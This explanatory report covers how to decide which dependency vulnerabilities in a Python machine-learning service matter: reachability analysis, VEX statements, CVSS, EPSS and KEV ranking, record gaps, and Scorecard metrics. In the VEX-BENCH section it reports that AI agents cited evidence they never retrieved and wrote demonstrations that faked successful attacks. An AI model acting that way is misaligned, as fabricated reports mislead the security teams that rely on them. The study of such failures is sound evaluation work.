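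A little arithmetic shows why a few gaps matter so much. If a tool finds each call with probability $r$, and only one path of $k$ calls leads to the flaw, the chance of finding the whole path is

$$r^k$$

when the misses are independent. With $r = 0.9$ and five calls, that is 59%. Several paths to the same function would improve the odds, while a blind spot that affects every path would not.

Comparing two call graphs may not reveal missing calls. In both the handmade graph of asciinema and Joern's graph, the same 66 functions were unreachable, but 57 of them ran. The researchers also tried a rule that changed a function's label from "unreachable" to "unknown" when there were signs of missing calls nearby. It caught 62 of asciinema's 113 errors but none of the five with possible security problems.

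*DyPyBench* (2024) makes a broader comparison, using calls recorded in 39 Python projects. According to Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, static graphs from the tool PyCG contained only 49% of the recorded calls. Most of the missing calls were to Python's built-in types, such as lists, so the figure probably overstates the risk of missing a flaw in a package.

### What tracing adds and misses

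Tracing records which functions run while people or automated tests use a program. It handles the `reader` example easily because Python has already chosen a function by the time the call happens. A function that appears in the trace is reachable, at least with the settings and input used in that run.

A function that doesn't run during a test may still be reachable. Three of asciinema's five flagged functions ran only in extra scenarios the researchers wrote, such as uploading recordings and sending notifications. Sublist3r was tested without a network connection, so its code for processing successful search results never ran.

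This limitation is especially serious in security, because attackers look for input that ordinary users don't send. A month of traces from the document service might cover thousands of normal PDFs but no malformed tables. So the team could use a trace to restore alerts that static analysis had wrongly dismissed, but shouldn't use it to dismiss others.

### How many alerts remain

Estimates of how much reachability analysis shortens the list of alerts vary widely, partly because researchers ask different questions. Podder and colleagues looked for paths to flawed packages in 30 open-source AI-agent applications. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) checked whether 16 projects in four languages used the specific functions that were flawed. Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for paths to flawed native functions from Python packages that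 require a version of another package containing the flawed native library.

| Study | What the researchers looked for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podder and colleagues, Python alerts only | A path to the flawed package | 100% | 72.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Use of the flawed function | 113 alerts | 42 alerts |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | A path to the flawed native function | 3,831 packages | 312 packages |

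The small reduction in Podder and colleagues' study is unsurprising, because they counted a package as reachable if a path led to any part of it. Their graph also treats imports and declared requirements as links, so a package can count as reachable even if the application never calls it. In the document service, this method would keep the alert about the numerical library's old file format.

Most of the 92% reduction in the third result comes from the image package Pillow. Of the 3,831 packages, 3,424 required a flawed version of Pillow, and only 104 of these could reach the flawed function, which loads characters from fonts. Of the other 407 packages, 208, or about half, could reach flawed code. For pycurl, which transfers files over the internet, 44 of 56 packages could reach it. Reachability analysis seems to help most when a package does many things and the flaw is in a part that few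 people use.

Zhou and colleagues went further and inspected all 113 alerts by hand, but confirmed only nine. The four Python projects had 28 alerts, of which four were real, all in the music organiser beets. Checking whether the projects used the flawed functions removed 71 of the 104 false alarms and kept all nine confirmed flaws.

That perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the inspection relied partly on searching for references to the flawed functions. The filter and the people checking it could both have missed a call made through something like `READERS`. Sixteen projects are also too few to estimate a low error rate. Podder and colleagues are more cautious, and usually lower the priority of "unreachable" alerts instead of deleting them, because static analysis can miss calls.

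Another reason the check is difficult to automate in Python is that public records of flaws usually list the package and the affected versions, but rarely give the flawed function in a form that software can read. Someone often has to read the advisory or the code change that fixed the flaw before the search can start. The database for the Go language does give the function in a readable form. In 12 Go projects, Zhou and colleagues' automatic tool reduced 121 alerts to 31, though they didn't check those results by hand as they had the first set.

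### Recording the answer in a VEX statement

Someone who has investigated a flaw can publish the conclusion as a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which software can read, so that others don't have to repeat the work. *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) explains that a VEX statement identifies a product and a flaw, gives a status such as "affected" or "not affected", and can include a reason. The invented company could state that version 1.4 of its service is not affected by the numerical library's flaw because the service never calls the flawed function. A customer's scanner could then hide the alert for that flaw.

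Zhou and colleagues stress that VEX only communicates a conclusion. It doesn't check whether the conclusion is right, and a statement can also become outdated. If the developers started reading the old file format in version 1.5, copying the statement from version 1.4 would hide a real problem.

The few project maintainers who responded to *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) supported VEX if tools could produce it automatically, though some thought it might duplicate what scanners already report. VEX also has no single standard, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require it.

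### Testing AI agents on VEX decisions

Writing a correct statement takes expert time, so researchers have begun testing whether AI agents can do the investigation. In September 2026, Shi, Tsien and colleagues published *VEX-BENCH*, a set of 75 such tasks. They searched 100 popular GitHub repositories for proposed code changes that mentioned a CVE number and updated a dependency. They then removed changes that affected only tests or examples, or that listed more than five CVEs.

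Five people with experience in software engineering and security then labelled the cases, spending about half an hour on each. They first labelled the same 15 cases separately and discussed their disagreements. At least one other person then reviewed each label and confirmed 88.3% of them without changes. The final set has 30 Go cases, 25 Java cases and 20 Python cases, from projects with a median of about 273,000 lines of code.

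An agent received a project's source code and a CVE number. It could search the web and run commands, but had to find the flawed function itself. It then decided whether the flaw affected the project and, if not, chose one of four reasons: the flawed code was absent, the project couldn't reach it, an attack required a setting that was off by default, or an attack required an environment the project didn't use. The flaw did not affect the project in 53 of the 75 cases, and in 38 of those the project couldn't reach the flawed code.

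The researchers ran nine models three times each. Claude models used the agent software Claude Code, GPT models used Codex, and the others used OpenCode. In the table, precision and recall are for "affected" verdicts.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Precision | Recall | Verdict and reason correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 88.7% | 72.7% | 78.2% | $1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 76.4% | $0.60 |
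| GLM-5.1 | 84.4% | 77.8% | 68.2% | 74.7% | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 74.6% | 68.2% | 76.0% | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.2% | 79.1% | 53.0% | 66.7% | $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.8% | 68.4% | 75.8% | 67.1% | $0.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.8% | 74.5% | 66.7% | 72.9% | $0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.9% | 62.7% | 40.9% | 58.7% | $0.03 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 71.1% | 75.1% | 54.6% | 59.1% | $0.04 |

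The share of correct verdicts makes the weaker models look better than they are, because always answering "not affected" would score 70.7%. Recall matters more if a company plans to hide alerts automatically. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same overall score, but Claude Opus 4.6 is safer as a first filter because it missed fewer than three of the 22 affected projects per run, while GPT-5.5 missed about six. However, Claude Opus 4.6 raised about six false alarms per run, compared with two for GPT-5.5.

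The models also made different mistakes in the reasons they gave. GPT-5.5 often said that an attack required a special setting when the official answer was that the code was unreachable. Shi and colleagues reviewed five of these cases and found that both explanations fit in four, so the scores somewhat understate how well GPT-5.5 understood them. Claude Opus 4.6 more often called unreachable code a real danger. Across four representative models, Python was the hardest language for both verdicts and reasons, but the size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 20 Python cases.

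Conventional tools did much worse. The scanner Trivy, which mainly matches versions, had a precision of 26.0% and a recall of 59.1%. Google's OSV-Scanner can also check whether a program calls a flawed function, but the researchers could test this only on the Go cases. Its percentages imply that the check cut false alarms from 22 to 15 and wrongly dismissed one of the seven affected projects. The sample is small, but it shows that such a check can dismiss a real problem, an error that a count of removed alerts doesn't reveal.

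Barsch and colleagues object that VEX-Bench relies on each agent's own account of its investigation, which may be made up. They recorded agents' actions separately and found agents citing evidence they had never retrieved and writing demonstrations that faked a successful attack. Their test used 54 cases in C and C++, a third of which involved libraries with no known flaw. Average accuracy across affected and unaffected cases was only 55.6% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and 66.7% for Qwen 3.8, the best model working alone. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. Agents did worst on the libraries with no known flaw, where they often reported a problem anyway.

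These scores don't show that newer models are worse at the task, because the programming languages and cases differ, and Barsch and colleagues counted "potentially affected" as "affected", which penalises cautious answers. Qwen 3.8's score rose to 81.9% when four other agents reviewed its evidence and it tried again. The document service's developers could reasonably let an agent investigate each alert, as long as a person checks the cited code before publishing a "not affected" statement.

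### Code that runs without a call from the application

Reachability analysis assumes that the danger is a mistake at a known place in the code, which the application must call to trigger. This assumption fails for a hijacked release because the attacker can choose when the malicious code runs. The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8, for example, ran whenever Python started, so a call graph of the application would have shown no path to it.

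Importing a Python package also runs code, because Python executes the package's `__init__.py` file. *PyTrim* (2025) notes that a dependency can therefore run code even if the program never uses any of its functions. If an attacker put malware in that file, an import left over from an old experiment would be enough to run it.

The numerical library in the document service can therefore be dangerous even though its known flaw is harmless there. The developers could safely postpone fixing the function that reads the old file format, because the service never calls it. But if an attacker hijacked the library's next release, malware in it could steal the service's API keys as soon as the inference server imported the library. The developers would then need to find out whether any of their machines had installed that release, and a "not affected" statement about the old file format would not help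 them do that.

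## Ranking known flaws

Ruling out unreachable flaws shortens the invented company's list, but the developers still have to decide which remaining flaws to fix first. New flaws also keep arriving, with more than 100,000 CVEs disclosed in 2026 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Four public systems can help rank flaws, but they measure different things and are easy to confuse.

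### What the four systems measure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw would be if someone exploited it, from 0 to 10. It doesn't estimate whether anyone will. The current version is 4.0, but scores from version 3.1 are still common, and its formula is easier to follow. For a flaw whose effects stay within the flawed component, the base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

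$$\text{exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{impact} = 6.42 \times \left[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right]$$

The factors in the first line describe where the attacker has to be ($AV$), how difficult the conditions are ($AC$), what login the attacker needs ($PR$) and whether a victim has to do something ($UI$). $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored as 0, 0.22 or 0.56.

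Suppose a flaw in the PDF parser lets an attacker take over the machine, but only under difficult conditions and only if a person opens the file. Its exploitability is 1.62 and its impact is 5.87, so it scores 7.5. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet crash a program, without stealing or changing anything, has an exploitability of 3.89 and an impact of 3.60, so it also scores 7.5. Denial-of-service flaws, which include crashes like this one, make up a large part of the flaws recorded in machine-learning packages. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* counted 206 of them, more than of any other type.

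The base score also describes a flaw in general, and a particular installation may differ. The invented service opens every uploaded PDF automatically, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to open it. Without that condition, the parser's score would be 8.1.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a flaw, anywhere in the world, in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model recalculates the scores daily from about 1,400 signals, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. These include published exploit code and attacks recorded by sensors and decoys (*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, 2026). If the scores are well calibrated, attackers will be seen exploiting about 40 of every 100 flaws that score 0.40. The current version, EPSS v5, came out on 15 June 2026 and covers every published CVE, more than 318,000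 in total, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here* by Empirical Security, which develops the model.

CISA added both LiteLLM flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2026. The catalogue lists flaws without scoring them, and attackers may already be exploiting a flaw that isn't on it.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. An analyst reaches a decision by answering a few questions, such as whether attackers already exploit the flaw. In an example from *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), attackers are exploiting a flaw that has a high technical impact and serious consequences for a power plant. The resulting decision is "Act", which means fixing the flaw immediately. The first version of SSVC appeared in 2019, according to CERT/CC.

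In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that requires US federal agencies to use a similar method. It asks whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole exploit, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control. The four answers have 16 possible combinations, each with a deadline. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), by a company that sells vulnerability scanners, gives examples:

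| In KEV? | Other answers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Total control | 3 days, and check whether an attacker has already got in |
| No | Exposed, automatable, total control | 3 days |
| Yes | Not exposed, not automatable, partial control | 14 days |
| No | Not exposed, automatable, partial control | 60 days |
| No | Not exposed, not automatable, partial control | Next major upgrade |

CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out its own exposure. In a trial at one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls them "bordering on unrealistic". It also points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that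 attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws with no patch.

KEV deadlines can differ a lot from what CVSS suggests. Trent (2026) reports in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that on 20 November, CISA added four flaws to KEV and gave agencies three days to deal with them. Three had a CVSS score of 9.8, but the fourth, in SAP's NetWeaver portal, scored only 6.5. A company that fixed only flaws scoring 7 or higher would have ignored it.

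### Coverage and efficiency

Roytman and Jacobs (2019), in *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*, judged a rule for choosing flaws by two measures, which are the same as recall and precision:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{exploited flaws that the rule selects}}{\text{all exploited flaws}}$$

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{exploited flaws that the rule selects}}{\text{all flaws that the rule selects}}$$

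Low coverage means attackers exploit flaws the team chose not to fix, and low efficiency means the team spends most of its time on flaws nobody attacks. Selecting every flaw gives perfect coverage but very low efficiency, so neither measure means much without the other. Effort is the share of all flaws that the rule selects.

The first and third rows below come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* (March 2025). The second comes from *Performance*, a later benchmark page by the same company.

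| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| CVSS 9 or higher | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% |
| EPSS v4, with a cutoff that matches the first row's coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

The first test covered about 239,000 flaws. The CVSS 7 rule selected roughly 121,000 of them, while the EPSS rule selected about 14,000 and caught about as many exploited flaws. The company has announced only one performance score for version 5, 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

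These results come from the model's own developer, and they measure the kind of observed activity that the model was trained to predict. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a harder and more independent test in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication, removed flaws already in KEV, and selected the top 5% by each score. Then they checked which flaws CISA added to KEV over the following 180 days.

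| Flaws published | Selected by each score | Later added to KEV | Found by CVSS | Found by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

EPSS did much better in 2025, and CVSS couldn't have caught up even if ties between its scores had been broken differently. The 2026 result could easily have gone the other way, because so many flaws have the same CVSS score. In version 3.1, a flaw scores 9.8 if anyone can easily exploit it over a network, without a login or a victim's help, and gain complete control. Only flaws that also affect something beyond the flawed component can score higher. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws were tied at 9.8 for 1,678 places on the list. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave the places to the flaws published first. Other choices among the tied flaws could have found 3 to 9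 of the 40 in 2025, and 1 to 5 of the 11 in 2026.

Even in 2025, EPSS had only 40% coverage and 0.83% efficiency, far below the 47% efficiency its developer reported. Much of that gap comes from the stricter definition of success, since CISA lists few of the flaws for which sensors detect exploit attempts. New flaws also have less history to learn from. Both groups used EPSS v4, so the test doesn't show whether v5 would do better. But a team that fixed every flaw on both 2025 lists would still have missed 21 of the 40.

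### Three flaws in the document service

The invented company's scanner reports three flaws. The first is in the numerical library, in a function for an old file format, and the service never calls that function. The second is in the inference server, which accepts connections only from the company's own program. The third is in the PDF parser, which handles files from any customer. The developers multiply each flaw's EPSS score by an exposure factor, which is their rough guess at how easily an attacker can reach the flaw. A factor of 1 means that anyone can send input to the flawed code, and 0 means that nobody can. All the numbers are made up.

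| Flaw in | CVSS | EPSS | Exposure factor | EPSS × exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical library | 9.8 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Inference server | 8.1 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| PDF parser | 7.5 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 |

The library ranks first by CVSS, the server by EPSS, and the parser by the product. Ranking by the product seems the most sensible here, because the other two rankings leave out what the developers know about their own service.

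The parser's lead over the server is also fragile. The two tie when the server's factor is 0.020/0.40 = 0.05, and the server comes first at anything higher. Hardly anyone can estimate the factor well enough to tell 0.02 from 0.05. If the developers later found that another internal program passed customers' text to the server, they would probably have to raise the factor well above 0.05. The library's rank is more secure, because even if there were a 10% chance that the reachability analysis was wrong, and the developers used 0.1 as the factor, its product would be only 0.001.

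The product looks like a probability but isn't one. Let $H$ mean that someone exploits the flaw in this particular service within 30 days, and $S$ that someone observes exploitation anywhere. Then

$$P(H) = P(S)\,P(H \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(H \mid \text{not } S)$$

EPSS estimates $P(S)$. The product would equal $P(H)$ only if the exposure factor were $P(H \mid S)$ and the last term were zero. The parser's factor of 1 means that any customer can send it a file, not that an attack on this company is certain as soon as somebody attacks anyone else. The last term isn't zero either, since an attack may go unobserved. The product also double-counts some of the exposure, because attackers tend to exploit software that is often exposed, and EPSS scores already partly reflect that. It also leaves out the harm an attack would do. If the inference server held the keys to every customer's data,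 the developers might reasonably fix it first.

CISA's questions avoid the false precision, but they also work poorly for libraries. They do not cover whether the application calls the flawed function, so the numerical library's flaw would get the same deadline whether or not the service could reach it. The directive also counts a machine as exposed only if outsiders can reach it at its own network address. If the company moved the parser to a separate machine without a public address, the deadline could become longer, although customers' files would still go to the same flawed code. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the wording of the questions. runZero, which sells tools for finding exposed machines, expects people to struggle with what counts as "publicly exposed".

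### Gaps in the official records

The scores depend on public records, and the best-known source of those records has become less complete. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, used to try to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. Its analysts processed a record of nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, but the backlog still grew.

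SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that since 15 April 2026, NIST has processed only flaws that meet certain priorities, such as those in KEV, which it aims to handle within one business day. The others still appear in the database, but NIST adds information to them only if someone asks and it has time. It moved the backlog from before March into a "Not Scheduled" category and no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that assigned the CVE number has provided one. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August NIST asked for ideas on rebuilding the database with more automation, with comments due by 13 October.

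A small Python library seems unlikely to qualify as a priority until somebody attacks it. This is less of a problem for finding affected versions, because GitHub's advisories and OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, list package names and affected versions directly, whereas the NVD relies on a general naming scheme for software products (*A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, 2026). But these sources aren't fully independent of the NVD. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that 99.3% of the GitHub advisories it examined referred to the NVD. GitHub's own review can also add delays, according to earlier work that Shifat and colleagues cite.

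Missing details are a much bigger problem in the NVD than missing entries. Only 47 entries were missing in a comparison of about 5,000 records. The same 2025 study found that CVEs from bug-bounty reports were missing 1.78 times as often as those from advisories, which is relevant to machine-learning software because so many of its recorded flaws come from the bounty platform huntr.

Severity scores also depend on who assigns them. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data for early 2026, 59.7% of flaws had a CVSS score from a source other than the NVD, and 8% had no usable score. Without the outside scores, the CVSS list included none of the 11 flaws that CISA later added to KEV. Scorers can disagree about a single flaw. A week after publication, CVE-2025-68613 had a score of 9.9 from an outside organisation, which put it in the top 5%. By day 30 the NVD had given it 8.8, and it dropped out of the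 top 5%. CISA added it to KEV in March 2026.

Disagreement between systems is less surprising, since they measure different things. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) describes a study by Koscinski and colleagues that ranked 600 Microsoft flaws using CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's exploitability index. Only five flaws were in all four top-100 lists, so a team that switches systems can expect a very different list of urgent work.

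None of these tests reports separate results for machine-learning packages, so how well EPSS predicts attacks on them is unknown. A rule to fix every flaw rated high or critical would not narrow the list much, since 100 of the 162 PyPI advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected had those ratings. KEV also leaves out many attacked products. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) followed flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. CISA had listed in KEV 72% of the exploited flaws in products from a group of large US technology firms, but only 16% of those from thousands of other vendors, from companies like Samsung and Dell to developers of website plug-ins. Most machine-learning packages presumably belong to that broader group, so their absence from KEV is weak evidence that they are safe.

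Flaws without a CVE number don't appear in EPSS or KEV. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) gives flaws in AI systems its own numbers, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found only 40 public entries for 2022 and 2023, and the database doesn't cover deployed systems. If the invented service's model had a weakness without a CVE number, the developers would have to judge its urgency themselves.

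Even the dates in the records can be wrong. MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, has acknowledged inaccurate publication times in 87% of its own recent records, according to *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026). These errors could distort studies of how quickly attackers exploit a flaw after publication, although the size of the errors matters more than how many records have them.

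### When AI finds and exploits flaws

EPSS learns from past attacks, so its scores are most reliable when the near future resembles the past. AI systems that find flaws and write exploits could make the scores less reliable. The scores would be too high if defenders used these systems to publish many flaws that attackers never exploit, and too low if attackers used them to exploit flaws before the usual warning signs appear.

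So far the evidence for the first is better. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws and write working exploits with little human help. Mosk compared these firms with Chinese firms, which could not use the model, and with 26 other large firms that did not yet have it. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. The comparison with the 26 other firms suggests that this share fell because total disclosures rose by at least two-thirds, while the number of flaws exploited within three months of publication hardly changed, at about 6.5 a month.

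Suppose firms used to publish 1,000 flaws a month, of which attackers exploited 14. If firms now publish 2,000 and attackers still exploit 14, the average chance of exploitation has fallen from 1.4% to 0.7%. A model whose scores still averaged 1.4% would predict 28 exploited flaws. It might still rank the flaws in the right order, but a team that fixed everything above a set score would do about twice as much work for the same benefit.

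Public exploit code, one of the model's signals, may also be losing its predictive value. Exploit code for the firms' flaws increased roughly in step with disclosures, but attacks did not. If researchers can easily write a demonstration for almost any flaw, a demonstration is weaker evidence of what attackers will do.

These results are tentative. The study follows only 13 of the organisations that had access, and Mosk calls the fall in exploitation "suggestive rather than established". The counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. The firms are also some of the best-resourced software makers in the world, whereas volunteers maintain many Python packages. Most importantly, defenders had a head start because attackers didn't have Mythos Preview, so the study can't show what happens once attackers have a model as good.

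The model may indirectly affect smaller packages. Outside researchers who had worked only on the favoured firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. If some of these researchers turn to machine-learning libraries, recorded flaws there will rise even if the code gets no worse.

Retraining should correct some of these problems, but only after the new pattern appears in the data. According to Empirical Security, EPSS v3 became slightly less accurate over its two years of use, and that was before models like Mythos Preview. According to a company press release (Empirical Security, 2026), the developers trained v5 partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind". But the published comparison with v4 dates from 4 May, less than a month after the firms' early access became public, so it is weak evidence of how well v5 handles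 the change. A new version can also change the scores when attackers' behaviour has not changed. Empirical Security's *EPSS* shows that the same cutoff produced different amounts of work under v3 and v4, so the invented company should record the version and date with each score and check its cutoff after every release.

Fast attacks are harder to correct for. A week after publication, CVE-2025-68613 had an EPSS score of 0.035, which put it in the top 5%, but by day 30 its score was 0.638. A team that checked the score only in the first week would have missed this eighteenfold rise. CISA expects AI to shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. According to industry figures that Tenable cites, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws, which is already longer than the 30 days an EPSS score covers.

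In the document service, this matters most for the PDF parser. Its score of 0.02 may be low mainly because nobody has published an exploit, and a capable model might write one in an afternoon. The inference server's score could rise just as quickly, but an attacker would still have to get into the company's network first. If a fixed version of the parser exists and passes the service's tests, the developers gain little by waiting for the parser's score to rise.

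## Ranking packages with no known flaw

The flaw ranking for the document service leaves out the gateway client, which has no recorded flaw and therefore no EPSS score. Yet the client handles the company's keys to every model provider, and attackers hijacked a real gateway, LiteLLM, twice in 2026. To rank packages like this, the developers must estimate how likely an attacker is to take over each one and how much harm a malicious release could do. They can work out the harm largely from their own service, but they have to estimate the likelihood from indirect signals because it depends on other people's passwords and habits.

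### What a malicious release could reach

A package normally runs with all the privileges of the program that loads it. Suppose the company runs its inference server on a separate machine and gives the provider keys only to its main program.

| Component | Where it runs | What a malicious release could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Security scanner | Build pipeline | Publishing credentials and the service's own code |
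| Tokeniser | Main program and inference server | Provider keys, customers' documents and the local model's answers |
| Gateway client, retrieval framework, HTTP client, PDF parser | Main program | Provider keys and customers' documents |
| Inference server, numerical library | Inference server | Text sent to the local model, and its answers |

The gateway client ranks no higher than the PDF parser here, because malware in either could read the same keys. The developers could lower the parser's rank, without learning anything about its maintainers, by moving it into a separate process that has no keys and no network access.

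These differences in harm can outweigh a lot of uncertainty about likelihood. If a hijacked gateway client would cost the company $200,000 through stolen keys, and a hijacked numerical library would cost it $20,000 through tampered answers, the library would have to be ten times as likely to be hijacked to deserve equal attention.

The number of dependents is more useful for judging harm to everyone else. PyPI's staff can use it to see which hijacked release would spread furthest, but a malicious package with only one dependent can still steal the company's keys.

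Likelihood and harm are also linked, since attackers prefer valuable targets. BoostSecurity reports that before researchers identified LiteLLM as the victim in March, a message hinted at a target with more than 35,000 stars on GitHub. A package whose compromise could do a lot of harm therefore probably deserves a higher likelihood estimate too.

### OpenSSF Scorecard

The best-known signals of likelihood come from Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation. Scorecard examines a project's code repository and rates about 18 security practices from 0 to 10. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) describes how it assigns these scores.

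| Check | Weight | What the tool looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-Workflow | 10 | Risky patterns in GitHub pipelines, such as running strangers' code |
| Code-Review | 7.5 | Signs that a second person approved recent changes |
| Maintained | 7.5 | Recent code changes and replies from project members |
| Signed-Releases | 7.5 | Signature files in the last five GitHub releases |
| Pinned-Dependencies | 5 | Missing version numbers in Dockerfiles, shell scripts and GitHub pipelines |
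| Packaging | 5 | A GitHub pipeline that publishes the package |
| Security-Policy | 5 | A file called `SECURITY.md` |
| Contributors | 2.5 | Contributors from at least two organisations |

The overall score is a weighted average,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on a check and $w_i$ is its weight. The average skips any check for which the tool finds no conclusive evidence. Suppose that a project scores 10 for Code-Review, 10 for Maintained and 0 for Security-Policy. Its average is 150/20 = 7.5. If Signed-Releases is inconclusive, the average stays at 7.5, but a 0 would lower it to 150/27.5 = 5.5. A project can therefore do better by leaving no evidence than by failing a check.

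This matters for hijacked releases because the checks on publishing are often inconclusive. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) ran Scorecard on 146,951 repositories of npm packages. The two publishing checks, Signed-Releases and Packaging, were each inconclusive for about 97% of them, partly because Scorecard looks for releases on GitHub but most projects publish through a package registry.

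Maintainer activity is easier to measure but doesn't distinguish packages well. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites an analysis in which 75.9% of PyPI packages scored 0 on the Maintained check. Some of those projects have no active maintainer, while others may be small libraries that are finished. The number of maintainers is also ambiguous, because a second maintainer can review changes but also has an account that someone could steal.

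Scorecard doesn't check whether maintainers use two-factor authentication, because GitHub and GitLab keep that private. OpenSSF warns that projects can reach the same total score in different ways, so the individual checks are more informative. For the gateway client, the developers would learn more from the Code-Review and Dangerous-Workflow results than from an overall score of 6 or 7.

### The Criticality Score

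OpenSSF's other measure, the Criticality Score, estimates how important a project is to open-source software as a whole, and is closer to the harm axis. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* gives the formula:

$$C = \frac{1}{\sum_i \alpha_i}\sum_i \alpha_i\,\frac{\log(1+S_i)}{\log(1+\max(S_i,T_i))}$$

Here $S_i$ is a measurement of the project, $\alpha_i$ is its weight, and $T_i$ is a threshold above which a larger $S_i$ does not change the score. The logarithms keep very large values from dominating it.

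| Measurement | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 |
| Mentions in other projects' commit messages | 2 | 500,000 |
| Age in months | 1 | 120 |
| Months since the last update | −1 | 120 |
| Contributors' organisations | 1 | 10 |
| Code changes per week | 1 | 1,000 |
| Comments per issue | 1 | 15 |
| Releases in the past year | 0.5 | 26 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |
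| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |

In the index's worked example, a sample project with 4,000 contributors and 39,830 mentions scores 0.84. The calculation divides by 9.5, the sum of the positive weights. The formula requires including the negative weight too, which would lower the sum to 8.5 and raise the score to 0.94. It would also let some projects score above the supposed maximum of 1.

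A hypothetical library could be just as old and mentioned by just as many projects, but have one maintainer, two releases a year, five issues closed and updated in 90 days, one comment per issue and hardly any code changes. After division by 9.5, its score would be only 0.38, because most of the formula measures how busy a project is. The mentions are also a rough substitute for a dependency graph. They work for languages without a package registry, but they can miss dependents whose developers never write the library's name in a commit message.

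Users can change the Criticality Score's weights (OpenSSF, 2023), but no choice of weights would show what a package can reach inside a particular company. OpenSSF (2022) acknowledges that many users depend on niche projects and that organisations' security needs differ. If the invented company's gateway client had only 50 users worldwide, it would have a low Criticality Score but still have the same access to the company's keys.

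### Whether good scores predict anything

The studies of Scorecard test whether it predicts known flaws, which are easier to count than hijacked releases. In 2022, Zahan and colleagues found that scores for security practices explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in reported flaws among npm and PyPI packages. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported flaws, possibly because better-run projects get more scrutiny.

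Zahan and Williams got a more favourable result from their much larger npm sample, which counted open flaws in each project and its dependencies. When they matched repositories by age, size and popularity, those with above-average scores had about 1.9 fewer open flaws, against a mean of 16.4. A regression also linked higher scores to faster repairs of flawed dependencies, but the matched comparison linked them to repairs that took about 75 days longer.

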